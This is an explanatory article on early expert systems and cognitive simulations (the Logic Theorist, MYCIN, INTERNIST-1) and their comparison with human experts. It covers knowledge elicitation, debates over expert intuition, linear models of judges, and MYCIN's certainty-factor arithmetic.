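# Expert systems and cognitive simulations in medicine, nuclear crises and air traffic control, compared with human experts

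## What are expert systems and cognitive simulations?

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying knowledge its builders took from human experts. Researchers wrote the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, for tasks such as working out the structure of a molecule or identifying an infection, and businesses adopted them widely in the 1980s. A cognitive simulation is a program meant to reproduce how a person reasons. The two can look similar, since both often consist of rules of thumb gathered from people who do the job. But an expert system succeeds when its answer is right, whereas a cognitive simulation succeeds when it behaves as a person would in the same situation, including making the same mistakes.

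Chess programs show the difference. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence, built NSS with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, and MATER with George Baylor. The biographical article *Herbert A. Simon* contrasts these programs, which examined a narrow selection of moves as human players do, with Deep Thought and HiTech, which were more powerful and relied on massive search. Deep Thought is the better choice for winning games, but it is a poor model of how a grandmaster finds a move, because no grandmaster looks at that many positions.

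Expert systems and cognitive simulations need different tests. Builders of an expert system compare its output with a reference standard, such as an autopsy finding or a panel's verdict, and score human experts against the same standard. Builders of a simulation need a record of which possibilities people considered, in what order, and where they made mistakes.

### One rule and the machinery around it

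Here is a rule of the sort a doctor might give a programmer:

IF the patient has a fever AND a stiff neck, THEN suspect meningitis.

Diagnosing meningitis from a fever and a stiff neck relies on a heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually gives a good enough answer without a full search or calculation. Someone with influenza and a strained neck has both symptoms without having meningitis, and some people with meningitis have no stiff neck. Doctors use such rules anyway, because working through every cause of fever would take too long. In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) treated this way of saving effort as central to intelligence. They argued that a system with limited processing resources is intelligent to the extent that it chooses well what to try next, so that real solutions tend to turn up early.

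An expert system stores facts and rules about a field in a knowledge base, separate from the inference engine, the procedure that applies them. The engine can run forwards, starting from the findings, applying every rule whose conditions they meet, and adding the conclusions to the stored facts. A conclusion such as "suspect meningitis" may then satisfy the condition of a rule about ordering a lumbar puncture. The engine can also run backwards, starting from meningitis as a possibility and looking up the rules that would establish it. If the record lacks a finding those rules need, such as whether the patient has a stiff neck, the system displays a question about it.

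Because the two parts are separate, a specialist can correct a rule without changing the engine, and the same engine can be used in another field once someone gives it different rules. Software firms sold engines with empty knowledge bases as "shells". The engine can also list the rules it applied, so a doctor who doubts a conclusion can see how the program reached it.

Expert systems can be brittle, meaning that they fail suddenly, often without warning, on cases outside the range they were built or trained to handle. If a patient has an illness that no rule covers, the engine still applies the rules it has and may print a wrong diagnosis without marking it as a guess.

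A cognitive simulation could contain the same rule and fail to apply it. For example, a doctor who has seen nine cases of influenza since breakfast may settle on influenza before checking the next patient's neck. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A faithful simulation would also settle on influenza, although this behaviour would be a bug in an expert system.

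Large language models, which now attract the most attention, work differently from both expert systems and cognitive simulations. A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text, without anyone writing in its knowledge as rules. It learns the link between stiff necks and meningitis, for example, from textbooks, articles and other text, rather than from a programmer who has interviewed a doctor. It accepts a case in free text, such as a referral letter with abbreviations and misspellings, whereas older programs needed replies to fixed questions. But its knowledge is spread over a vast number of numerical settings, so a reviewer cannot find the meningitis rule and amend it. The model will give reasons on request, but these are also generated text and, unlike an inference engine's list of the rules it used, need not match the computation that led to the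 answer.

### From theorem proving to expert systems

Cognitive simulations came before expert systems. In the mid-1950s, Newell and Shaw at the RAND Corporation and Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in elementary logic. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) presented the program as a psychological theory. They reasoned that a program that generates a behaviour also explains it, much as a differential equation describes a circuit.

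Newell and colleagues gave the Logic Theorist the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and had it try to prove the first 52 theorems of the second chapter in order. It proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each. The program worked backwards from the expression it had to prove and tried substitutions only in stored theorems that resembled that expression, roughly a tenth of the list. The main brute-force method that Newell and colleagues could devise would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years for proofs that took the Logic Theorist minutes.

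Two further runs give more direct evidence on whether the program resembled a person. In the first, the experimenters erased the proved theorems from its memory and gave it one of the later problems, Theorem 2.12, which it had earlier proved in about ten seconds. It failed. In the second, they restored one earlier theorem as a hint, and the program found a proof in fifteen minutes, though it needed three steps instead of one. Like the program, human students depend on the order of their exercises and benefit from hints.

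In 1958, the Logic Theorist was the first program to show that simple, fully specified steps can together solve a hard problem. It is weaker evidence about how human minds work. Newell and colleagues say they built it to prove theorems and did not fit it to human data. They compared it with people only qualitatively and left the detailed test to experiments then under way. The standard objection is that two things can do the same job by different processes. They replied that nobody had offered another mechanism that could do the job at all. That is a fair reply to a rival without a working theory, but it leaves open whether people reason in this way.

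Newell and colleagues could compare the intermediate steps the program printed with what a volunteer said while thinking aloud about the same problem. They described thinking aloud as a form of behaviour, like circling an answer on a test, and distinguished it from asking people for theories about their own minds. Builders of expert systems later used thinking aloud for knowledge elicitation, which means getting experts' knowledge by interview, observation or thinking aloud so that programmers can encode it.

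The approach spread quickly. The Social Science Research Council's *Simulation of Cognitive Processes* reports on a training institute that the council organised in the summer of 1958, with Ford Foundation money, to teach researchers to simulate human thinking by computer. RAND provided the rooms, its JOHNNIAC computer, and Newell and Shaw as teachers.

Expert systems grew out of disappointment with this line of work. Newell and Simon had gone on to look for general methods that would solve any kind of problem, but these did poorly on problems that normally call for a specialist. From about 1965, a group at Stanford University under Edward Feigenbaum took the opposite approach with DENDRAL, a program that identified organic molecules. Feigenbaum believed that a program's power comes far more from the knowledge it contains about its subject than from clever methods of inference. The 1970s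 brought MYCIN for infections, INTERNIST-1 for internal medicine and PROSPECTOR for mineral exploration, followed by R1, which configured computer orders. Expert systems boomed commercially in the 1980s, but by the 1990s the name had largely dropped out of use. Some people took this as proof that the technology had fallen short of its promise, others as a sign that rule engines had become ordinary software tools.

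### How closely did expert systems follow their experts?

For the most part, the programs did not reason like the experts who supplied their knowledge. In *Cognitive emulation in expert system design*, published in 1984 and again in 1987, Slatter examined the strategy of modelling an expert system on human thinking, which he called cognitive emulation. He found that designers had followed it only loosely. The teams behind MYCIN, DENDRAL, PROSPECTOR and R1 had little or no explicit aim of modelling how experts think. His exceptions were INTERNIST, which modelled a diagnostician's clinical reasoning, and PSYCO, a program for diagnosing indigestion that drew on known principles of human information processing.

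Slatter then set twelve typical features of expert systems beside the psychological research of the time. Six of them give the flavour:

| Typical feature of an expert system | Why engineers chose it | What psychologists had found in people |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in separate, independent rules | Easy to add, delete and amend | Experts bind knowledge into large, densely connected units |
| Unlimited working memory | No useful fact gets lost | Working memory is severely limited, even in experts |
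| A rule applies only if every condition matches | Simpler and more accurate | People cope with missing or wrong details by comparing a case with similar ones |
| Probabilities for uncertain evidence | Promise of accuracy | People, experts included, lean on non-statistical heuristics |
| Reasoning in one direction | Simple, and the available tools worked that way | Experts mix forward and backward reasoning flexibly |
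| Explanation by listing the rules applied | An accurate record, easy to produce | Experts often cannot say how they reached a conclusion, and may rationalise afterwards |

In each row there is a sound engineering reason for the departure from human thinking, and that is why the departures lasted.

Slatter thought that designers of expert systems could not avoid copying people to some extent, because the knowledge itself is human. He also expected users to accept a program more readily if they could follow its reasoning. And often a program could only be judged against the expert's opinion, so imitating the expert was a plausible way to score well. But a program judged this way is marked right for repeating the expert's mistakes and wrong for avoiding them.

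One argument against copying human thought was that people forget, handle negation badly and combine probabilities poorly. Experts also disagree, and a designer who wants to draw on several of them cannot sensibly average their ways of thinking. A program modelled purely on one expert, including that expert's weaknesses, cannot be expected to surpass the expert. Slatter cited a study of soybean diseases in which rules that a computer derived from examples gave better diagnoses than rules from a specialist. He favoured selective emulation, mainly for problems that formal methods could not solve and where psychologists understood the mental process involved. Few cases in commercial systems of the day met these conditions.

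Shadbolt found even this too hopeful in *Book review*, his review of Slatter's 1987 book on the subject. He separated a weak version of the idea, the wish to build systems in our own image, from a strong version, which holds that psychologists already have enough facts to guide design. He wondered whether human experts are reliable and transparent enough for anyone to want the weak version. The strong version, he argued, risks being circular, since psychologists had borrowed many of their newer ideas from artificial intelligence. They had also studied experts in only a few unrepresentative fields. Given the evidence in 1987, Shadbolt seems to have the stronger argument.

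Both men, though, were asking whether imitation makes for a better adviser. Imitation can also help predict how people will fail, and for that a program must model the human weaknesses that Slatter counted against emulation. The Cognitive Environment Simulation was designed to do this by imitating the thinking of nuclear plant operators.

### Why medicine, nuclear crises and air traffic control?

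Errors in all three fields can kill, and experts are scarce. A small hospital at night may have no infectious-disease specialist to call. Time is also short. An air traffic controller who spots a conflict (two aircraft predicted to come closer than the required minimum distance) may have only minutes to resolve it while handling other traffic.

Experts in some fields rarely face a real emergency. A hospital physician sees thousands of patients and learns what happened to many of them. A reactor crew may go a whole career without a serious accident outside the training simulator, and in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a trained crew badly misread its plant. No living leader has fought a nuclear war. This rarity makes a program that stores expertise attractive but also hard to build, because the rarer the emergency, the less experience there is to elicit from experts.

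Most advisory programs in these fields are decision support tools, which advise a person who makes the final decision. They carry a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or rely on the absence of a warning, despite other available evidence. For example, a doctor who would otherwise have checked a patient's neck may not do so if the screen shows no warning.

"Nuclear crisis" has two meanings here, and the tools for them have little in common. One is a reactor accident. Engineers can calculate how temperature and pressure respond when a valve sticks, and crews can practice on a full-scale copy of the control room. Programs for such accidents either help diagnose the fault from instrument readings or simulate the crew's behavior. Analysts can use these simulations in human reliability analysis, the part of a plant's risk assessment that estimates how likely people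 are to err in a given task.

The other meaning of "nuclear crisis" is a confrontation between nuclear-armed states. The main uncertainty is what another government will do next, which nobody can calculate from an equation. Researchers have a few historical cases, including the well-known Cuban missile crisis of 1962, as well as war games and programs that simulate leaders. They can check a simulated operator against real crews on a training simulator, but they have no comparable test for a simulated president.

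## How is an expert's judgement turned into a program, and can all of it be?

Suppose a hospital wants a program that warns nurses when a premature baby is developing an infection. The builders, known as knowledge engineers, start by collecting cases of babies whose outcomes they know, some who had an infection and some who only looked ill. They set some of these cases aside for testing.

An experienced nurse then works through some of the cases while thinking aloud, and the engineers transcribe what she says. The transcript, which psychologists call a protocol, shows which signs she looks at, in what order, and which possibilities she drops. She can't observe the baby in a written case, so the engineers also interview her about critical incidents, particular nights when she caught an infection early or missed one. They ask what she noticed first, what she expected to happen next, and what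 a new colleague would have overlooked.

Coding comes next. "He looked grey" has to become a condition that a program can check, so the engineers and the nurse must agree on how grey the patient has to look and for how long. According to Slatter, a common practice was to collect the knowledge as separate facts and rules and later compile these into something more compact, such as a decision tree.

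The engineers now run the program on new cases. When it gives a wrong answer, the nurse goes through the rules it applied and identifies the one that caused the error, or a condition that nobody thought to mention. After each repair the engineers rerun the old cases, because a rule that corrects the answer for one baby can make the answer for another wrong. They also need new cases for the next test, because a program repaired on a case will get that case right. The rules of MYCIN, the infection program, were developed through repeated rounds of testing and repair like this.

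### Why elicitation became the bottleneck

Getting knowledge out of people, afresh for every field, proved so slow that builders came to call it the bottleneck.

The experts often could not say what they knew. The infected babies come from a real study, recounted in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) by Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for studying the errors of intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein, a psychologist known for studying its successes. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. They could describe the cues only when researchers asked about specific incidents. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a program built from adult medicine would have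 counted them as evidence against infection.

Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, attributed part of the difficulty to practice, which makes a skill so automatic that the expert may be unable to describe it. He also noted that experts are rare and short of time, and that some see the program as a threat to their status. People with senior titles and high salaries do not always perform well, so an engineer may spend months interviewing the wrong person.

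Experts can also behave differently in a study than they do at work. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) cites research on judges who set bail and passed sentence. The judges followed the published guidelines in laboratory exercises, but when researchers watched them unobtrusively in court, they relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. An engineer working from the laboratory exercises would have encoded the guidelines and missed the judges' reliance on those recommendations.

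An expert's account of their method can be accurate and still include steps the program may not need. Bolger describes experts in soil classification who consulted properties that had no bearing on the categories they were choosing between. They may have done this out of habit, or as a sensible check to rule out some other kind of soil. The engineer has to decide whether to include the rule, and the expert may not know why they follow it.

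Elicitation can still work very well. *Cognitive Engineering* (Wilson, Helton and Wiggins, 2013) describes a project in which researchers observed US Army soldiers who were unusually good at finding landmines, modelled how they processed the information, and designed training around the models. Detection rates rose from 5% to 95%. The researchers were teaching soldiers rather than a computer, so they avoided the hardest part of coding. A soldier can learn from a demonstration that nobody has fully put into words.

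### Do experts follow rules at all?

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart, who taught operations research there, thought the engineers were looking for rules that did not exist. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they argued that rules capture competence but not expertise. The argument grew out of their 1980 study, which the US Air Force had funded.

An instructor gives a student pilot rules about things anyone can recognise without experience, such as an instrument reading or the angle of the horizon. With practice the student starts to recognise patterns, such as being too high on the approach. Instructors teach these by pointing to good examples, because a list of features is not enough. Later the student sees whole situations in terms of his goal. When he is trying to land safely, he attends to his height and drift and ignores the terrain beyond the runway. Until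 he becomes an expert, he needs some principle to get from what he sees to what he does. An expert needs none because he has met so many situations that each one calls up its own response, and he flies worse if he stops to reflect on what he is doing.

So people rely less on rules as they become more skilled. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) restated the case in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, writing that experts can recall the rules they once used and act on them again, but then become as halting and clumsy as they were as learners. A program made of such rules should reach competence and stop there. According to the book, when things are proceeding normally, experts "don't solve problems and don't make decisions", a line that Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) take up again in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*.

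Much of the support for this came from performers' own reports, pilot interviews and training manuals. That is weak evidence for the key step, since an expert who notices no rule may still be using one, and the brothers conceded that the opposing view could not be proved wrong. Their stronger argument was that even the most complicated expert systems had failed to reach true expert level wherever anyone could verify their performance.

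Klein also found experts acting without weighing up alternatives. In the 1980s he and his colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting crews. They expected a commander under time pressure to compare just two options, but the commanders usually came up with only one. A commander recognised the kind of fire he was facing, and a plausible action came to mind with it. He then imagined carrying it out in that building. If he foresaw a problem, he changed the plan to fix it, and he turned to the next most plausible action only if he couldn't. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. It includes a deliberate step, the mental rehearsal, which the Dreyfuses' description of normal expert performance leaves out. Other researchers found the same pattern in military command and on offshore oil installations. But studies of this sort usually identify experts by their colleagues' opinions,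 so they are better evidence of how respected commanders decide than of how often they are right.

If experts work by recognition, perhaps a program can do the recognising. Herbert Simon had long held that intuition is nothing more than recognition, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to something stored in memory. He and William Chase estimated that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which a computer can store. The Dreyfuses replied that somebody still has to specify what makes a new case similar to an old one, and what to do when two similar cases call for different actions. They argued that experts cannot help with this because they are not aware of making any such comparison.

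A neural network doesn't need such a specification, because it adjusts itself to examples. The brothers thought this approach far more promising than rules, but they doubted that a network would generalise as people do. They retold what they called a legend from the early days, about a network that the army trained to spot tanks among trees. It did well until someone tried it on new photographs. It had learned to detect shadows, because the training photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one. The brothers also pointed out that two networks can give the same answers on every training case but different answers on a new one, so there is little reason to trust either.

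Systems trained on data have since settled part of this dispute. In 2017 the company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which was given only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself, and beat one of the strongest conventional programs, though it also searched ahead. Large language models pick up medical knowledge that no doctor dictated as rules. The brothers' 1992 verdict that networks performed at much less than expert level is out of date. Their claim that a network must share the brain's size, architecture and even its socialisation before it can generalise as people do seems out of date too. But their central point, that expertise comes from exposure to cases and not from a written theory of the field, has held up rather well, because the systems that overtook expert systems learned that way. The tank problem also remains, since a network can still score well for the wrong reason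 and its owners may not find out until conditions such as the weather change.

### Formulas that beat the judge they copy

Psychologists were fitting formulas to experts' decisions, without asking the experts for their reasons, long before neural networks were good enough to be used this way. The results were hard to reconcile with the view that intuition is the most valuable part of an expert's judgement.

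Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using 11 personality-test scores per patient. For each psychologist, Goldberg built a formula from the 11 weights that best reproduced that person's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The psychologists' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28 on average and their formulas at 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In 25 of the 29 pairs, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist. When Goldberg built the formulas on only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

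The explanation is in the algebra:

judge's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

formula's accuracy = G × Re

Re measures how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and G measures how closely the judge's weighted sum agrees with that one. Rs measures how closely the judge keeps to his own weights. C is positive when his departures from those weights reflect something real that a weighted sum misses. Goldberg's averages were 0.68 for G, 0.46 for Re, 0.77 for Rs and 0.08 for C. With these values, straying from their own weights lowered the correlation between the psychologists' judgements and the diagnoses by about 0.07, while their feel for subtler patterns raised it by only about 0.05. People get tired, bored and distracted, and rate the same profile differently on different days, whereas a formula always gives the same profile the same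 rating.

Averaging the answers of all 29 psychologists worked better still, at 0.35. Fitting a formula to the average brought no further gain, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise. Experts' answers can therefore be usefully averaged, even though Slatter was right that a designer cannot sensibly average their ways of thinking.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, then asked whether the experts' weights mattered at all. For each of five data sets, he and Bernard Corrigan had replaced the weights with 10,000 sets of random ones, keeping only the direction in which each variable should count. They also tried weighting every variable equally. The figures are correlations with the true outcome.

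| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas copied from judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| First-year grades (students at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| First-year grades (students at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings (admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
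| Values assigned to ellipses (laboratory task) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights beat both, so the judges' contribution was not a precise sense of how much each factor matters. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had coded from the same biopsies did.

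This helps knowledge engineers, because asking an expert which signs matter, and in which direction, is far easier than asking for the rules that combine them. However, several of the judges in the table were students rather than experienced professionals, and all five tasks presented the information as neat numbers, unlike the signs of a deteriorating baby. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than their formulas did (74% correct against 72%). But when Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, 72% of the formulas did better than their loan officers. Bolger adds that the gap between expert and formula is small in many such tasks, probably because the available information does not allow anyone to do well. People may also do better than formulas when a rare fact overrides the usual pattern.

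### When is an expert's intuition worth copying?

Intuition seems to have served Klein's commanders much better than Goldberg's psychologists. Kahneman and Klein set out to establish when a professional's intuition deserves trust, expecting to disagree, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, where observable cues have a stable relation to what happens next, and long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback to learn those regularities. The expert's own confidence is no substitute for either, because people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy, and they can't tell a skilled hunch from a lucky one by how it feels.

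The article describes medicine as a fairly regular environment. The neonatal nurse also gets quick feedback, when the blood test comes back, but elsewhere in medicine feedback is slower or misleading. The article repeats the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and his predictions usually came true. An engineer who chose him for his record would have built a harmful practice into the program. A doctor may also be excellent at some diagnoses and poor at others that feel no different.

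Kahneman and Klein's conditions seem to hold for routine air traffic control, although they do not discuss it. Aircraft move within physical limits and mostly keep to their clearances, and a controller learns within minutes whether two of them stayed apart. But a controller who turns an aircraft that would have passed safely anyway may never find out that the instruction was unnecessary. Controllers are therefore probably better at avoiding conflicts than at judging which apparent conflicts are real.

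A reactor behaves regularly even in an accident, but crews get nearly all their practice on a training simulator, where they can learn only the regularities its designers thought to include. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a similar position, who were sent into a burning skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Their years of fighting ordinary fires had not prepared them for this.

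Of the three fields, nuclear crises are the least suited to an expert system. Kahneman and Klein class long-term political forecasting as an environment with effectively no regularity to learn. They rely on a study by Philip Tetlock, in which highly educated specialists forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. That finding does not transfer directly to a crisis, which lasts days or weeks, and Kahneman and Klein count warfare among the fields that are uncertain but still reward skill. But a general can study many wars, while no leader has had repeated practice at nuclear crises. Knowledge engineers could no doubt still get plenty of rules by interviewing the advisers, but they would have almost no outcomes to test them on.

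## How did the first medical programs reason about a patient?

Medicine, unlike nuclear crises, has a large supply of cases with recorded outcomes. In the 1970s, three teams drew on that experience in different ways. MYCIN, from Stanford, chained together rules from infection specialists to choose antibiotics. INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, scored hundreds of diseases against a patient's findings. In Leeds, F. T. de Dombal's team calculated the likely cause of a patient's abdominal pain from counts of earlier patients rather than from specialists' rules.

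### Working backwards from the treatment

Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, split MYCIN's task into four decisions: which organisms are causing significant disease, what they probably are, which drugs might work against them, and which of those drugs to give. A single goal rule combines the four decisions, and each consultation is an attempt to apply that rule to one patient. In paraphrase, the rule is that if some organism needs treatment, and the program has considered organisms not yet found in any culture, it should list the drugs that may work and pick the best.

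The inference engine starts with no information on whether any organism needs treatment, so it searches for rules that would settle this. It finds one that applies to organisms associated with significant disease. Five more rules help establish whether this organism is significant. Under one of them, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. The engine therefore needs the site of the sample, and since no rule can infer it, the program prompts the doctor for it.

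Working backwards also reduces the number of questions. If a rule's first condition fails, the engine drops the rule without asking about its other conditions. The program requests laboratory results outright, but it tries to deduce matters of judgement, such as whether an organism is only a contaminant, before asking about them. A few basic questions, like the patient's age, always come first because Shortliffe found that physicians were annoyed otherwise.

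MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Here is one of them, again in paraphrase:

IF the organism's identity is uncertain, AND it is gram-negative (it loses the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain), AND it is rod-shaped, AND it is aerobic, THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

### A man with meningitis

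The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session about a real 34-year-old patient at Stanford, although MYCIN played no part in his treatment. His doctors had taken spinal fluid, but microscopy had shown no organisms and the culture was still pending. The user reported neurological symptoms and signs, and the program linked the spinal fluid to meningitis.

Question 35 was whether the patient had caught his meningitis in hospital. Instead of answering, the user typed WHY, and the program printed the rule it was working on. It had already established five conditions: the infection was meningitis, the stain showed no organisms, the infection was bacterial, the patient had not had neurosurgery, and he was more than ten days old. Under the rule, if he had also caught the infection in hospital, there was evidence for *E. coli* (0.75), *Klebsiella* (0.5) and some other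 bacteria. The user then typed HOW to see how the program had established that the patient was more than ten days old. The reply referred to question 2, where the user had entered the patient's age as 34.

Question 39 was whether the man had serious burns. The user typed WHY twice before answering yes. The program replied first with a rule linking burns to the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, then with the goal rule, one level further up the chain.

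The answer was again yes. The program inferred four organisms to treat without a positive culture: *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas*, *Klebsiella* and the pneumococcus. It recommended ampicillin plus gentamicin and calculated the doses from the man's weight. When the user ruled out ampicillin, it recommended gentamicin with penicillin instead.

The program chose drugs partly by the proportion of each organism's samples at Stanford Hospital that were sensitive to each drug in the laboratory. For *Pseudomonas*, the proportion was 0.96 for gentamicin and 0.65 for carbenicillin. The program also checked for reasons not to give a drug, such as an allergy, and tried to cover several organisms with as few drugs as possible.

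### How MYCIN added up uncertain evidence

The 0.8 in the rule about gram-negative rods is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that expresses how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. At +1 the conclusion is definite, at −1 the evidence rules it out, and at 0 there is no evidence or the evidence for and against it balances. The specialist who supplied the rule also supplied the number. Doctors who were unsure of an answer could also attach a number to it.

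To work out how certain a conclusion is, the engine takes the certainty of the rule's weakest condition and multiplies it by the certainty of the rule itself. In Shortliffe's example, the organism is certainly gram-negative (1.0), probably a rod (0.8) and perhaps aerobic (0.6). The rule's own certainty is 0.8, so the conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If any condition scores 0.2 or less, the engine does not apply the rule. The same arithmetic fits the meningitis session. The last figure the program listed for a bacterial infection was 0.98. Multiplying that by the hospital rule's 0.75 gives about 0.74, the figure the program printed for *E. coli* after applying the rule.

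Often more than one rule supports the same conclusion. If the first gives it X and the second gives it Y, the combined certainty is X + Y × (1 − X). For two rules at 0.6 and 0.5:

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 between the conclusion and certainty, and the second closes half of that gap. Applying the rules in the other order gives the same result, and the total can never exceed 1.

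The original MYCIN program added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. This meant that a single contrary rule could largely cancel many favourable ones. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter from the MYCIN project, describes how eight or nine favourable rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, and one contrary rule at 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just low enough for the engine to ignore it. In about 1977 the team adopted a gentler formula, which leaves the same conclusion at about 0.99.

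A certainty factor measures how far the evidence moves belief and takes no account of where belief started, so a factor of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (Adams, 1976) gives an example with two diseases. Evidence raises the probability of one from 80% to 90%, which closes half the gap to certainty and gives a factor of 0.5. The same evidence raises the other from 20% to 80%, which closes three-quarters of the gap and gives a factor of 0.75. A program that ranks diseases by certainty factor would therefore put the less likely one first. This mattered less in MYCIN because it recommended treatment for all the leading candidates and did not have to choose one.

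### When two clues are really one

The combining formula treats each rule as separate evidence. Suppose the 0.6 comes from a fever on the nurse's chart and the 0.5 from a fever in a letter that somebody copied from the chart. The formula still gives 0.8, although the second rule has added nothing. Another copy at 0.5 would raise it to 0.9. The overlap is usually less obvious, as when two blood tests both respond to the same inflammation. Ten rules at 0.1 each combine to 0.65, which is reasonable if they rest on ten separate clues but far too high if they all repeat the same one.

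Adams showed that much of MYCIN's scheme, which its designers had meant as an alternative to probability theory, follows from that theory if the pieces of evidence are independent both among patients with the disease and in the population as a whole. Together, these conditions are very restrictive. If a disease affects one patient in eleven, a finding with a factor of 0.7 makes it eight times as likely by the definition Adams used, which raises its probability to eight in eleven. A second, independent finding with a factor of 0.5 would multiply that probability by six, taking it past 400%. The second factor would have to be under 0.04 to keep the probability at or below 100%. The specialists who supplied the numbers judged each rule separately, so they had no way of noticing the conflict.

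Members of the project argued over the same point by email in February 1976. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, had given many of them small factors that were meant to accumulate. Bill Clancey, then a student, doubted that anyone could weigh a fact apart from its context, because some combinations of findings make no medical sense. Yu replied that he had separated the facts because he believed they were independent. They could not settle the question by looking at the rules, because whether findings are independent depends on how they occur together in patients.

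In practice, the flaw did little harm to MYCIN. Adams thought this was because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor to the nearest fifth. The list of organisms changed in three cases, but the drugs did not change in any, probably because one antibiotic covers many organisms. Small errors in the factors therefore matter less in choosing antibiotics than they could in a program that had to pick one diagnosis.

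The theory behind certainty factors held up less well. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* showed that the original definition of the factors contradicts the formula for combining them. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which Shortliffe himself wrote with Heckerman, later recommended replacing them with belief networks, a method firmly based on probability theory. A belief network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each link. Its builder can draw an arrow from the disease to the inflammation, and from there to each of the two blood tests. The tests together then never count for more than direct observation of the inflammation would.

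### INTERNIST-1 and its three numbers

INTERNIST-1 was meant to cover all of internal medicine, and researchers later reused its design to simulate reactor operators. Harry Pople, a computer scientist, built it around the diagnostic expertise of Jack Myers, a prominent clinician. Myers and his students wrote a profile of each major disease. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) reported in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* that the program had more than 500 profiles and about 3,550 findings, the product of 15 person-years of work.

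Each finding in a profile has two numbers. Its evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding should make a doctor think of this disease. Its frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. For recent vomiting in alcoholic hepatitis, the numbers are 0 and 4, because most of these patients vomit but so do people with many other illnesses. A third number, the import, is the same for every disease. It ranges from 1, for a finding that is easy to disregard, to 5, for one that absolutely must be explained. Miller and colleagues said the numbers were judgements because the medical literature mostly lacked real measurements.

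The program converts them into points:

| Value on the scale | Finding present and explained by the disease (evoking strength) | Finding expected but absent (frequency) | Finding present but not explained (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

The following case and its diseases are invented. A patient has jaundice (import 5), a fever (import 2) and a swollen knee (import 3), but no itching.

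| Finding | Disease A | Disease B | Disease C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | strength 3: +20 | strength 2: +10 | unexplained: −40 |
| Fever | strength 1: +4 | unexplained: −6 | unexplained: −6 |
| Swollen knee | unexplained: −10 | unexplained: −10 | strength 4: +40 |
| No itching | not expected: 0 | expected, frequency 4: −15 | not expected: 0 |
| Total | 14 | −21 | −6 |

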